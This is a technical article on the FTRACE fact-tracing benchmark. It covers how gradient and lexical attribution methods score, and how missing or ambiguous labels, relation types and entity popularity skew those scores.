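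To see which choices mattered for TracIn, Akyürek and colleagues changed one setting at a time and tuned the others again. The table shows the change in MRR, in percentage points:

| Change | Fine-tuning checkpoints | Pretraining checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unit normalization | −3.4 | −32.9 |
| Remove the optimizer correction | −3.8 | −7.2 |
| Use one checkpoint instead of three | +0.5 | +0.6 |
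| Include the marker that ends the answer | +5.5 | −24.8 |

Only the pretraining column supports firm conclusions, because the margins of error in the fine-tuning column are between 4.6 and 6.4 points, about as large as the changes or larger.

Unit normalization had the largest effect. TracIn's formula assumes that the model moves along the raw gradient, but Adafactor, the optimizer used for mT5, first rescales each parameter's gradient based on the size of its recent gradients. The optimizer correction applies the same rescaling inside TracIn, which brings the formula closer to the steps the model took.

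The end marker is the same for every answer, so it carries no information about the fact. Including it sharply lowered the pretraining scores, but with fine-tuning checkpoints it raised Recall@10 by 13.0 points. If that gain is relative to the 56.0 in the main results, TracIn's recall would be about 69, well above BM25's 60.9. The main results don't include that score, so they may understate the recall TracIn could reach.

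Both TracIn and the embedding method worked best with the embedding layer, a table that gives each token a vector before the model processes any context. For the embedding method, using this layer means averaging the vectors of the words in a text without regard to their order, which is close to word matching. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the method's success comes from lexical similarity.

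Training on an example changes only the embeddings of tokens that occur in it, so TracIn's embedding-layer score is a sum over the tokens that the query and the example share. This probably explains the two unrelated people named Husain. But the score can still reflect context, because the gradient passes back through every layer, which makes the size of each change depend on the whole model.

The advantage of the embedding layer may not hold for other models or tasks. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, compared layers in models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that the middle attention layers gave better influence scores. Their task was to find training examples with deliberately added errors. Word overlap with a query helps much less in that task than in fact tracing, so their finding doesn't contradict the 2022 result.

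### How researchers use it now

The 2022 scores come from early methods tested on a small model, but researchers still use the dataset. *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a 2025 survey, lists FTRACE among the standard resources for tracing outputs to training data, though it incorrectly gives the domain as news instead of Wikipedia.

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) used FTRACE to test their new attribution method on mT5-small. On a scale from 0 to 1, TRAK reached an MRR of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. BM25's score is close to its 2022 score, as expected for a method that ignores the model. TracIn's score is far lower than before, and Park and colleagues warn that the figures are not comparable because the models differ. A TracIn score on FTRACE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model, checkpoints and layers produced it.

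In 2025 Jiao and colleagues adapted part of the dataset for models that write text from left to right. They took 285 facts, put the instruction "Complete the sentence by filling in the blank" before each example, and used a training set of 6,708 examples. BM25 again scored highest on all three models, with an MRR between 0.68 and 0.85, compared with 0.32 to 0.47 for the best gradient method. Jiao and colleagues attribute the gap to the similar wording of queries and supporting examples, and built a different test for their main results.

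Yu and colleagues used the full dataset in October 2026, again with mT5-small. Fine-tuning raised the model's top-prediction accuracy from 10.7% to 33.7%. They counted a fact as newly learned if the top prediction was wrong before fine-tuning and right after, a looser rule than the 2022 one, and found 8,437 such facts. They tested each method by removing its top-ranked examples, retraining the model and measuring how many facts it lost, rather than by using the labels to grade rankings.

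Yu and colleagues also tackle saturation in the formula, in addition to filtering the facts. They replace the usual loss, $-\log p$, with the negative log-odds:

$$L_{\text{odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

The new gradient points in the same direction for each token but lacks the factor $(1-p)$. This matters most when a target has several tokens. With the usual loss, a token predicted at 0.98 has its gradient multiplied by 0.02 and one predicted at 0.5 has it multiplied by 0.5, so the uncertain token can dominate the total even if the confident one expresses the fact. Normalizing the total doesn't correct this imbalance. On FTRACE-TREx, the new loss made all three gradient methods tested better at finding examples whose removal damaged the model's answers. The new loss can't show where a model learned a fact that it already knew before fine-tuning,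 so the filter is still necessary.

### The limits that its makers acknowledged

Akyürek and colleagues tested a single model and caution that others might give different results. They also say that the T-REx labels are partly automatic and may contain errors. In their introduction, however, they promise "unambiguous ground-truth information" and describe the T-REx sentences as "comprehensively annotated", although the makers of T-REx never measured how many labels were missing.

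Even if every label were perfect, the test would have another limit, because a model can infer a fact from other facts. For example, Akyürek and colleagues note that a model could use a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu to infer that he was born in Hawaii. T-REx mostly labels direct statements, so the Honolulu sentence would usually count as wrong.

Park and colleagues add that the evidence for a fact can be split between sentences. A model could infer which country has the largest pyramid from one sentence that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt, but neither would be a labelled proponent. A model might also learn a pattern instead of a fact, they note. If trained on a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian, it might correctly call a person from Korea Korean. The filter for newly learned facts doesn't exclude such cases,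 because the model did learn the answer during fine-tuning, but from sentences labelled irrelevant in the answer key.

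## What does the matching miss, and can entailment models correct the labels?

The T-REx evaluation measured precision but not alignment recall, the share of fact-stating sentences that the alignment finds. Low recall can change which tracing method looks best.

### How a true statement goes unlabelled

A sentence must pass several steps before it gets a label, and it can fail at any of them. Four of the examples below are made up, and two come from studies discussed in this section.

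| Cause | Text | Fact that gets no label |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted alias | "Marie Curie was born in the Polish capital." | (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) |
| Pronoun | "She was born in Warsaw in 1867." | The same |
| Paraphrased relation | "Marie Curie was a native of Warsaw." | The same |
| Statement across two sentences | "Marie Curie was born on Freta Street. The street is in Warsaw's New Town." | The same |
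| Unannotated entity | "Call Your Girlfriend was written by Robyn…" | That Robyn wrote the song |
| Triple absent from Wikidata | An article naming Max Martin and Shellback as producers of a Taylor Swift song | That Shellback produced it |

The song title is a problem because it is not a noun phrase, and some software looks for entities only among noun phrases.

The three aligners of Elsahar and colleagues differ in what they miss. NoSub recovers many statements that use pronouns and some that span two sentences, but it misses a sentence about Curie's birth in an article on radium. Paraphrased relations affect only SPO, the one aligner that requires a relation phrase. None can match an alias or entity that the linker fails to recognize.

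*Construction of Paired Knowledge Graph* (Mousavi, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) compares what several datasets extract from the same sentence. In this sentence, Morgan Lander becomes lead vocalist and one of the guitarists of the band Kittie, and Tanya Candler completes the lineup on bass. T-REx attaches two triples, both about Lander belonging to the band, and has no label for Lander's occupation or for Candler.

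A failed search is also weak evidence that no sentence exists. In *Bridging Structure and Semantics*, Cui (2026) searched Wikipedia for sentences expressing Freebase triples and found none for many of the triples. Cui cautions that the search covered only certain pages, so the evidence may well be elsewhere.

### How many statements go missing

The best measurements come from DocRED, a dataset for training programs to extract facts from whole Wikipedia articles. To label the articles, software proposed triples, mostly from Wikidata, and people then removed wrong ones and added missing ones. In *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022) had two experts relabel 96 of these articles without suggestions, which took about half an hour per article. The new labels contained 3,308 facts. The software had proposed 1,167 of them (35%), and the original annotators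 had added only 47 of the other 2,141. Huang and colleagues explain that finding a missing fact means checking every pair of entities, which the suggestions were meant to avoid.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) reached almost the same figure with a different method in *Revisiting DocRED*. They used three extraction models to propose further triples for 4,053 articles and had people check the proposals. In the articles reserved for evaluation, the average rose from 12.3 to 34.7 triples per article, so about 65% had been missing. Of the 22.4 triples added per article, 6.7 came from logical rules instead of human checks. One such rule is that if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A.

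These figures probably overstate the problem for fact tracing. Both studies count facts that Wikidata lacks, such as Shellback's role as producer, but a benchmark that takes its queries from Wikidata has no queries about those facts. How many statements of a known fact the matching misses is more relevant. The 24% estimate for FactNet is closer to measuring that, though it comes from a different matching procedure.

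The software also misses some kinds of facts more often than others. Huang and colleagues call a relation popular if it is among the 100 most used in Wikidata. By their counts, the software found 41% of the facts with popular relations and 30% of the others. It was also more likely to miss facts about little-known entities. An answer key built this way is therefore probably least complete for obscure facts, which already have few sentences stating them.

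### Looser and stricter matching

Looser matching finds more true statements but also accepts more false ones. Christodoulopoulos and Mittal (2018) measured this trade-off in *Simple Large-scale Relation Extraction from Unstructured Text*. They checked 1,000 examples by hand from two ways of matching Wikipedia sentences to the knowledge base behind Amazon's Alexa assistant:

| Which names the software accepts | False positives | False negatives |
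|---|---|---|
| Any noun phrase that names any entity in the knowledge base | 67% | 3% |
| Only names of entities directly linked to the article's subject | 1% | 39% |

The loose method fails because a large knowledge base contains an entity for almost any word. In a sentence about a man who came home "at the end of the war", it took "end" to mean a cause of death and labelled the sentence as stating that the Second World War is a cause of death. The strict method avoids this by building a separate list of names for each article. The list for an article on a politician might include the person's university and party, but not "end".

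The 39% figure overstates how much strict matching misses, because in 62% of the false negatives the knowledge base did link the two entities, but by "subclass of" instead of the tested relation, "instance of". Without these cases, false negatives fall to about 15%. With Wikidata as the knowledge base, the strict method had about 1% false positives and 5% false negatives, so it lost little by being strict. All these percentages are shares of the checked examples, not of the true statements in Wikipedia, so none of them measures alignment recall.

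### When missing labels change the ranking

Missing labels would matter less if they lowered every method's score equally. Let $p$ be a method's true precision, and let $r$ be the share of the true passages it retrieves that have labels. If the key contains no wrong labels, the measured precision is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = p \times r$$

Suppose the labels cover 90% of the true passages that a word-matching method retrieves, but only 50% of those that a semantic method retrieves, because the semantic method finds more paraphrases.

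| | Word matching | Semantic method |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Share of true passages with labels | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Measured precision | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The semantic method is better, but the benchmark ranks it lower. If the labels covered 70% for both methods, the semantic method would correctly rank first, with 0.56 against 0.42. The order flips when the ratio between the coverages (here 0.9/0.5, or 1.8) exceeds the ratio between the true precisions (0.8/0.6, or 1.33).

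Wrong labels can add to the bias. If the key marks as correct a share $f$ of the false passages that a method retrieves, the method's measured precision rises by $(1-p)f$, where $p$ is its true precision. Distant supervision tends to mislabel sentences that name both entities, and word matching tends to retrieve those sentences. If $f$ were 0.1 for word matching and 0 for the semantic method, their measured precision would be 0.58 and 0.40, respectively.

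An experiment by Tan and colleagues comes close to testing the basic formula. They took Re-TACRED, a dataset in which people had labelled the relation between two entities in a sentence, and deleted 30% of the positive labels. The precision of an extraction model fell from 90.6% to 65.6%, close to the 63.4% the formula predicts (0.7 times the original figure). But they deleted labels from the training data too, which changed what the model learned, so the result doesn't cleanly confirm the formula.

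The relabelled DocRED articles show the effect of labels that were missing naturally. Huang and colleagues trained five extraction models on the original labels and scored them against both the original and the new labels. The last column of this table divides each model's precision on the original labels by its precision on the new ones. This ratio equals $r$ because the new labels include all the original ones.

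| Model | Precision, original labels | Precision, new labels | Coverage $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 50.2% | 66.6% | 0.75 |
| GAIN | 60.0% | 81.1% | 0.74 |
| SSAN | 63.1% | 84.5% | 0.75 |
| ATLOP | 66.3% | 90.3% | 0.73 |
| DocuNet | 66.9% | 89.1% | 0.75 |

The original labels understated every model's precision by 16 to 24 points, but coverage was nearly the same for all five, so the models' ranking hardly changed. ATLOP overtook DocuNet on precision. DocuNet fell from first to third on F1, which combines precision and recall, but only 0.4 points separated the top three on the new labels.

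This is only partly reassuring for fact tracing. The original key contained 37% of all the facts in these articles, yet it covered about 75% of the correct facts that the models found. The models had trained on labels with the same gaps, so they had learned to find the kind of fact that gets labelled. Fact-tracing methods have no such shared training, so the share of their correct results that the labels cover could differ much more between methods. BM25 doesn't train on the labels, but like the matching software, it relies on names appearing in the sentence. The 90% and 50% figures above are invented, and nobody appears to have measured $r$ separately for BM25 and gradient methods on FTRACE.

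### How Chang and colleagues rebuilt the sentence labels

Chang and colleagues needed labels for single sentences, whereas the T-REx workers had judged whole abstracts. They kept only facts that they could match unambiguously between T-REx and *KILT*, which supplied lists of alternative names. Within an abstract that carries a triple, their software labels a sentence in either of two ways:

1. The marked positions of the subject, the object and the relation phrase all fall inside the sentence. A pronoun such as "she" doesn't count as the subject or object, because a reader of that sentence alone couldn't tell whom it meant.
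2. The sentence contains at least one known name for each entity, ignoring capital letters.

The second rule recovers sentences whose entities T-REx failed to mark. Chang and colleagues found many false negatives without it, but they acknowledge that it biases the labels slightly towards lexical matches. It also drops the requirement for a relation phrase, so it is again distant supervision, restricted to abstracts that are supposed to state the fact.

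In the Andorra abstract, for example, the opening sentence contains "Andorra" and "Catalan", so the second rule would label it as stating the official language, although it only gives the country's name in Catalan. The sentence "The official language is Catalan" doesn't contain "Andorra", so neither rule would label it. BM25 would probably also rank the opening sentence higher, because it shares both names with the query.

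The rebuilt key has an average of 2.5 labelled sentences per fact, out of 19.6 million. Because there are so few, one missing label can change a score considerably. Suppose four sentences state a fact and only two have labels. A method that ranks the two unlabelled sentences first and second and a labelled one third gets a reciprocal rank of 1/3 instead of 1, even though its top three results are all correct.

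### Entailment models as labellers

An entailment model can recognize a paraphrase that matching rules miss, but only if it is given the sentence. *WEBIE* applies its filter only to pairs that distant supervision has already produced.

Mousavi and colleagues try to delete wrong labels and add missing ones in their dataset, LAGRANGE. They first match triples to sentences by name, including triples about other entities in the sentence, and then delete any triples that an entailment model rejects. Next they train a model on the remaining sentence-triple pairs to generate triples from text, and add its new triples to the data. LAGRANGE has 4.0 triples per sentence, compared with 2.6 in their version of T-REx, partly because they discard long sentences with few triples. A fact-tracing benchmark can't discard such sentences as freely, because the model under study was trained on them too.

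Chang and colleagues used an entailment model where no labels existed at all. They wanted to trace facts to C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages on which they had trained their own language models. Labelling every passage for every fact was impractical, so they graded only the passages that each method retrieved. The grader was a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, trained on entailment data. For each retrieved passage, the procedure runs as follows:

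1. Software splits the passage into sentences and forms every run of three consecutive sentences.
2. The entailment model scores how strongly each run supports the completed query, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA".
3. The passage gets the highest of these scores and counts as stating the fact if that score is at least 0.50.

The three-sentence window deals with two of the causes in the first table, pronouns and statements spread over two sentences. A pronoun usually refers to someone named a sentence or two earlier, so the name usually falls inside the window. The procedure still misses a statement if the subject's name last appeared four sentences earlier.

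To check the grader, Chang and colleagues read 100 passages it had accepted and 100 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. They report a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%, which probably means 13 errors among the accepted passages and 11 among the rejected ones. They describe 54% of the errors as fuzzy cases, where a passage implies the fact but may not strictly entail it. That percentage is consistent with 13 of the 24 errors.

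It is sometimes hard to decide whether a passage supports a fact. For a query about which country the Thompson River is in, their method retrieved a passage about a "Thompson River artist" who draws on the teachings of the Canadian First Nations. A reader would reasonably conclude that the river is in Canada, although the passage doesn't say so. Two careful people could label this passage differently, so some of the 24 errors (12% of the 200 passages) may come from an unclear definition rather than a weak model.

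### What these error rates mean when true passages are rare

The hand check used equal numbers of accepted and rejected passages. If the grader had accepted half of all the passages it saw, the results would mean that it recognizes about 89% of true passages and wrongly accepts about 13% of false ones. The next table applies those two rates to groups of 1,000 passages with fewer and fewer true ones:

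| True passages | True and accepted | False but accepted | Share of accepted passages that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 444 | 64 | 87% |
| 100 | 89 | 115 | 44% |
| 10 | 9 | 126 | 7% |

The grader is equally good in every row, and its acceptances become less reliable only because there are more false passages to accept by mistake. Over all of C4, a 13% false-acceptance rate would produce more than 46 million wrong labels for each fact. True passages are that rare in practice. In a sample of C4, Whitehouse and colleagues found that distant supervision matched fewer than 15% of sentences to *any* Wikidata triple, and a query concerns just one triple.

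The grader's false-positive rate on arbitrary web text must be far lower than 13%, though. Chang and colleagues count a method as successful on a fact if the grader accepts at least one of its top ten passages. If the grader accepted 13% of false passages independently, a method that retrieved only false passages would still succeed on about 74% of facts. Plain gradient dot products, which often retrieved long irrelevant passages, succeeded on 1.5%. The grader's false positives must therefore be mostly near misses, such as passages that name the right entities and hint at the relation.

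This makes the grader usable for ranked results, but its errors don't affect all methods equally. A method whose wrong results are near misses gains more from false positives than one whose wrong results are irrelevant. Near misses can also make a weak method look closer to a strong one. With the rates from the hand check, a true precision of 0.60 would measure as 0.58, and a true precision of 0.10 would measure as 0.20. The order stays the same here, but the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.38.

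### Judging pooled results

People who evaluate search engines have long faced the same problem, since nobody can read a whole corpus for every query. They usually solve it by pooling. In an evaluation such as TREC, which the US standards institute runs, the organizers merge the top results of all the competing systems, and human assessors judge everything in the pool. Each competing system then gets full credit for any relevant documents in its top results, however it found them. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, so a later system may get no credit for good documents that nobody judged.

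Tan and colleagues' revision of DocRED worked much like this. They merged the proposals of three models, two people judged each proposal, and a third settled disagreements. For the evaluation articles they repeated the process with retrained models. People accepted only 43% of the proposals in the second round, compared with 79% in the first, but this still added 6.0 triples per article. One round of pooling had therefore left a good deal unfound. On the other hand, there was little sign of bias against outsiders. JEREX, a model that had not contributed proposals, gained 13.6 points of F1 from the revision, and the three contributors gained 14.2 to 14.4. (Part of each gain came from better training data.)

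The same approach would be practical for fact tracing. Judging the top ten results of three methods for 200 queries would take at most 6,000 decisions, or about 50 hours at 30 seconds each. It would also show how $r$ differs between methods, which is needed to tell whether missing labels favor BM25. Chang and colleagues' grading of C4 is already a form of pooling, with an entailment model as the assessor. It avoids the problem of later systems because the model can label any new result.

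A large language model could replace the assessor. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea in *FASTTRACK*, a tracing method that narrows the corpus to relevant clusters and then uses a GPT model to judge whether each remaining passage supports the query. On 100 FTRACE queries with a pool of 10,000 examples, its choices had an F1 of 0.72 against the T-REx labels. A judge that always agreed with the labels would have reached 0.86, because the first stage drops some correct passages.

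The remaining gap comes from errors in both the judge's decisions and the labels. One query is about the President of the Executive Yuan, an office in Taiwan. GPT-4 rejected a labelled sentence that mentions "the Premier of Taiwan" because it didn't match this alias to the office. It also rejected a labelled sentence about a vice president of Taiwan, which Chen and colleagues think was mislabelled. Scoring a judge against T-REx labels counts both rejections as mistakes. Newer models would probably match the alias, but a better judge would still lose points wherever the labels are wrong.

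Recent benchmarks still use the old labels. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues used them to report what share of each fact's labelled proponents a method had removed, although their main measure doesn't depend on labels. Jiao and colleagues added 5,000 training examples that they treat as irrelevant to their 285 facts. If they drew these at random, missing labels would do little harm. Even if FTRACE had missed as many examples per fact as it labelled, only about 0.3 unlabelled true examples per fact would be among the 5,000. Searching the full corpus doesn't offer this protection, because a good method will find the true passages that the labels missed.

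A language model used as a judge may rely on facts from its training instead of the passage. For example, it may accept a passage as evidence that Curie was born in Warsaw even if the passage doesn't state this. Some of the T-REx crowd workers seem to have made a similar mistake. VITAMINC, a dataset that Chen and colleagues also used, can be used to test models for this mistake because it pairs passages that support a claim with similar passages that contradict it. For the claim that a company's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month, the supporting passage gives 221 million and a nearly identical contradicting passage gives 95 million. BM25 ranked these two passages first and second. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of the queries for supporting passages that the dataset had left unlabelled. On those queries, their method reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.98.

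## How do the choice of relations, famous entities and ambiguous answers affect scores?

A method's score depends on which facts the benchmark asks about, even if the answer key is perfect. Some questions have several right answers, or share an answer with thousands of other questions.

### How many answers a relation allows

Researchers sort relations by how many entities each subject or object can be linked to. In a one-to-one relation, such as "capital of", each subject has one object and each object has one subject. In a many-to-one relation, such as place of birth, each subject has one object, but many subjects can share it. In a many-to-many relation, such as "shares border with", a subject can have several objects and an object can have several subjects.

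Petroni and colleagues sorted LAMA's 41 T-REx relations this way. For each type, they reported how often BERT-large ranked the correct answer first, and how often a baseline would be right if it always gave the relation's most frequent answer:

| Type | Relations | Facts | BERT-large | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 74.5% | 1.8% |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 34.2% | 23.9% |
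| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 24.3% | 22.0% |

Only 3% of LAMA's facts belong to one-to-one relations, where a correct answer is good evidence that the model knows something about the subject. On many-to-many relations, BERT-large beat the fixed guess by 2.3 points. FTRACE takes its queries from LAMA, so it has much the same mix of relations.

France has eight neighbours in Europe, but a benchmark may label only Spain as the answer to "France shares border with ___". It then marks a method wrong for retrieving a sentence that says France borders Germany. This is reasonable if the aim is to find where the model learned about Spain, but less so if the model would have said "Germany" when left to answer freely, because the sentence then supports the model's own answer.

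Several right answers also make it harder to tell which facts a model has learned. Yan and Jia (2025) found in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* that a model listing several answers to one question, such as the cities of a country, first recalls all the answers and then suppresses those it has already given. A model that has learned all eight of France's neighbours may therefore give each a probability of about 1/8. Only one can rank first, so at most one of the eight border facts could pass FTRACE's filter for newly learned facts, even if the model learned all eight during fine-tuning.

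Petroni and colleagues reduce this problem by skipping the other correct answers when they rank a model's predictions, but this works only for answers that the dataset lists. For example, the labelled answer to their query "Sodium sulfide consists of ___" is "sodium". BERT-large's first three predictions were "water", "sulfur" and "sodium", and sulfur is just as correct as sodium.

For gradient methods, a little arithmetic shows which of the wrong sentences are most tempting. Let $p$ be the model's predicted probabilities for the query, and let $e_a$ be a vector with 1 for the answer $a$ and 0 for every other token. Let $q$ and $e_b$ be the same for a training example with answer $b$. In the model's last weight matrix, the dot product of the two gradients is

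$$\big[(p-e_a)\cdot(q-e_b)\big]\times(h\cdot h')$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the model's internal vectors for the two contexts. Suppose that $h\cdot h'$ is positive, and that the model divides its probability equally among France's eight neighbours and among Andorra's two. For the query about France and Spain, the first factor is then:

| Training sentence (hidden word in italics) | First factor |
|---|---|
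| France borders *Spain* | 0.88 |
| Andorra borders *Spain* | 0.44 |
| France borders *Germany* | −0.13 |

Training on the German sentence takes some probability away from Spain, so it gets a negative score. The sentence about Andorra has the right answer, so it gets a positive score even though it is about a different country. The gradients in earlier layers are more complicated, but they start from the same error signal. A gradient method is therefore more likely to retrieve a sentence with the right answer and the wrong subject than one with the right subject and another answer.

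### Answers that many questions share

This tendency matters most for many-to-one relations. For the query "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", a huge number of passages mention the USA, and training on many of them would make "USA" a little more likely, even though almost none mention Carleton College. FTRACE has many queries like this, with an average of about 14 for each distinct answer.

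Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, an earlier version of the FTRACE paper, tested how well a method can score using only the answer. Their same-answer baseline gives a score of 1 to every training example with the query's answer and 0 to all others. Its MRR of 14.5 in the final version of the paper depends on the candidate pool, which contained only 100 randomly chosen examples with the same answer. If the pool included every passage that mentions the USA, the baseline would score close to zero on queries with that answer.

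Akyürek and colleagues also calculated sub-scores, which show what the MRR would be if an example had to match only one part of the triple. The sentence about another BBC employee that BM25 retrieved for the Husain query, for example, matches the relation and the object but not the subject.

The column headings in the final version are wrong. The same-answer baseline always picks examples with the query's answer, so it should score near 100 for matching the object, but the table puts its 98.1 under "Subject". The earlier version has the headings right. For facts learned in pretraining, it gives the baseline 98.3 under "Object", 62.1 under "Predicate" (the relation) and 15.4 under "Subject". In the final version, "Predicate" therefore means the subject, "Subject" means the object and "Object" means the relation. With the headings corrected, the scores for newly learned facts are:

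| Method | Whole fact | Subject | Object | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 14.5 | 14.7 | 98.1 | 63.6 |
| BM25 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 88.3 | 85.7 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 48.6 | 49.2 | 99.5 | 88.7 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 62.4 | 64.0 | 86.5 | 75.0 |
| Embeddings, fine-tuning checkpoints | 64.3 | 66.3 | 94.1 | 80.5 |

Every method's subject score is within two points of its score for the whole fact. When a method finds a sentence about the right subject, that sentence nearly always states the right fact. FTRACE therefore mostly tests whether a method can find the subject, which suits a method that looks for rare names.

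TracIn's fine-tuning scores clearly show the "country: USA" problem. Its top example almost always had the right answer but was often about the wrong subject. Anyone who read the headings as printed would instead conclude that TracIn is nearly perfect at finding the subject and bad at finding the relation.

The relation scores overstate performance because an answer often implies the relation. For example, "midfielder" is almost always the answer to a question about a player's position. The same-answer baseline therefore reaches 63.6 without considering the relation at all, and TracIn with pretraining checkpoints scores only 11 points higher, at 75.0.

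More recent work suggests why embedding methods might also favour shared answers. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) examined the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, as it answered questions about people, towns and films. The relations differed, but the answer was always one of twelve countries. In the first layer, the states for all the questions formed a single cloud. By layer 15, most had separated by the country the model gave as its answer. The plots use the directions that best separate the countries, so they don't show how much of the overall similarity depends on the answer. If most of it does, an embedding method that uses late layers could treat a question about a film's origin and one about a person's citizenship as near matches when they share an answer.

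### Filtering out ambiguous questions

Chang and colleagues removed many of these problems before testing. They kept 1.2 million of the 2.3 million facts in *KILT*'s version of T-REx, covering 97 relations. They grouped these facts into six bands by how many passages in C4 mention both entities (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on up to a million). They then drew 1,000 queries from each band except the highest, which had only 415 suitable facts, for a total of 5,415.

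| Filter | What it prevents | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| No facts with several correct objects | Counting "Germany" as wrong because the label is "Spain" | France's borders, and people with two listed occupations |
| No facts from nine vague relations | Disputes over which of several answers is meant | What something is part of, or where a person lives |
| At least one passage that mentions both entities | Asking about facts that no single passage could state | Facts whose entities never appear together in C4 |
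| At most 1,000 facts per band | One level of popularity dominating the average | Most facts in the well-filled bands |
| At most 25 facts per band with the same relation and answer | "Country: USA" dominating the sample | Most facts with common answers |
| At most 100 facts per band for any one answer or relation | A single answer, such as "English", dominating across relations | More facts with common answers, and most facts from common relations |
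| At most 100 facts per band that all three model sizes get wrong | Filling the test with facts that the models never learned | Most of the hardest facts |

The nine excluded relations are "instance of", "subclass of", "part of", "has part", "facet of", "is a list of", "main subject", "residence" and "located in the administrative territorial entity". Several of these have correct answers at more than one level. For example, a village is located in a district, a county and a region, so a text that names any of them may be right. FTRACE has no such filter, and its templates include "is a subclass of" and "consists of", as well as "shares border with", "are twin cities" and "maintains diplomatic relations with".

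The caps on answers limit how much a method can gain by favouring a common answer. In a band of 1,000 queries, favouring passages about the USA could help with at most 100. The caps are less effective in the highest band, where 100 queries would be almost a quarter of the total.

The last filter makes the sample much easier than the full set. Chang and colleagues report an accuracy of 32.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, apparently on the full set of facts. On the 5,415 sampled queries, the model's accuracy is about 71%, with 1,592 wrong answers. The tracing scores therefore mostly concern facts that the model gets right.

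This selection may not change the tracing scores much. TrackStar's MRR on Wikipedia sentences was 0.358 for facts that the model predicted correctly and 0.379 for those it got wrong, and BM25's was 0.591 and 0.593. These similar scores are odd, because a model that doesn't give the labelled answer may never have learned the fact, so there may be no training example that taught it. A method still scores on the benchmark by finding a sentence that states the fact.

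### The ambiguity that remains

Chang and colleagues also traced the wrong answers themselves. For each of the 1,592 errors, they used TrackStar to retrieve ten passages from C4 for the answer that the model had given, and an entailment model judged whether any of them supported it. For 28.5% of the errors, at least one did. On closer inspection, many of these answers turned out to be correct too:

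| Query | Labelled answer | Model's answer | Why both can be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricky Gervais works as | comedian | actor | He is both |
| Victoria Park is located in the country | Australia | United Kingdom | Each country has a Victoria Park |
| City is located in the country | Finland | United States | "City" could mean almost any city |

The filter for several correct objects missed Gervais, presumably because the data listed only one of his occupations. It can detect ambiguity only where the knowledge base and the alignment are complete, so it removes an actor with two listed occupations but keeps one whose record is incomplete. It could not have caught Victoria Park, because there the subject is ambiguous. Wikidata has separate identifiers for the two parks, but the prompt contains only the name.

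In the third case, the top passage retrieved for "City" was about Many, a town in Louisiana, and included the words "Many city is located in Louisiana State". The entailment model accepted this loose match as support for the statement that "City" is in the United States.

The 28.5% may be higher or lower than the share of answers unfairly marked wrong. The entailment model accepts some near misses, which inflates the figure, but some correct answers may have had no supporting passage among the ten retrieved, which would lower it. When preparing the wrong answers for release, Chang and colleagues removed by hand the clearly ambiguous facts and the cases where the model had not followed the prompt, for instance by repeating a sentence. This cut the set by 39%, from 1,593 to 966, but they don't report how much of the reduction was due to ambiguity.

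These ambiguities affect the main tracing scores less than they affect the model's accuracy, because the main test traces the labelled answer regardless of the model's output. They matter more for finding out why a model made a mistake. In over a quarter of the cases here, the training data contained a passage that appeared to support the "mistake".

### Famous and obscure entities

The frequency bands follow a method from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. To measure how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, they counted the documents that mention both of its entities. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found the entities with the program DBpedia Spotlight, which T-REx also uses. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on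 128 processor cores.

The number of documents mentioning both entities predicted accuracy well. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Questions with few such documents don't seem to be harder in themselves, because people did best on those with the fewest. The number of mentions of only one entity was a weaker predictor. Among questions with fewer than five shared documents, neither the subject's count nor the answer's count was related to accuracy.

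A document can mention both entities in a fact without stating the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 trivia questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The share may be higher for simple triples, because trivia questions often combine several conditions, but 10,000 documents that mention both entities could easily include only a few thousand that state the fact.

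Chang and colleagues counted more loosely, matching any known name of each entity, ignoring capitalization, and not checking which entity the name referred to. For "City" and "Finland", this counts every passage that contains both the ordinary word "city" and the name of the country. Facts about entities whose names are common words therefore tend to fall in the highest bands, whether or not the entities are famous.

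For facts with 100 to 1,000 shared mentions, close to 40% of the passages that TrackStar retrieved from C4 stated the fact. The share fell for facts with more than 10,000 shared mentions, even though more mentions should make supporting passages easier to find. Chang and colleagues offer two explanations: some entities, like "City", match common nouns, and models learn common facts early in training, which leads to saturation. They don't measure how much each contributes. Removing facts about the common-noun entities from the top two mention-count bands and scoring the rest again would help separate the two effects.

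Because scores vary with popularity, the mix of famous and obscure facts can change which method scores higher overall. Suppose one method has an MRR of 0.60 on facts with up to 10,000 mentions and 0.20 on facts with more, while another scores 0.45 on both. In the sample that Chang and colleagues used, 26% of queries are about facts with more than 10,000 mentions, so the first method would score 0.50 overall and the second 0.45. If half of the queries were about such facts, the first method would score 0.40 and the second would still score 0.45. An overall score is therefore easier to interpret alongside a score for each popularity band.

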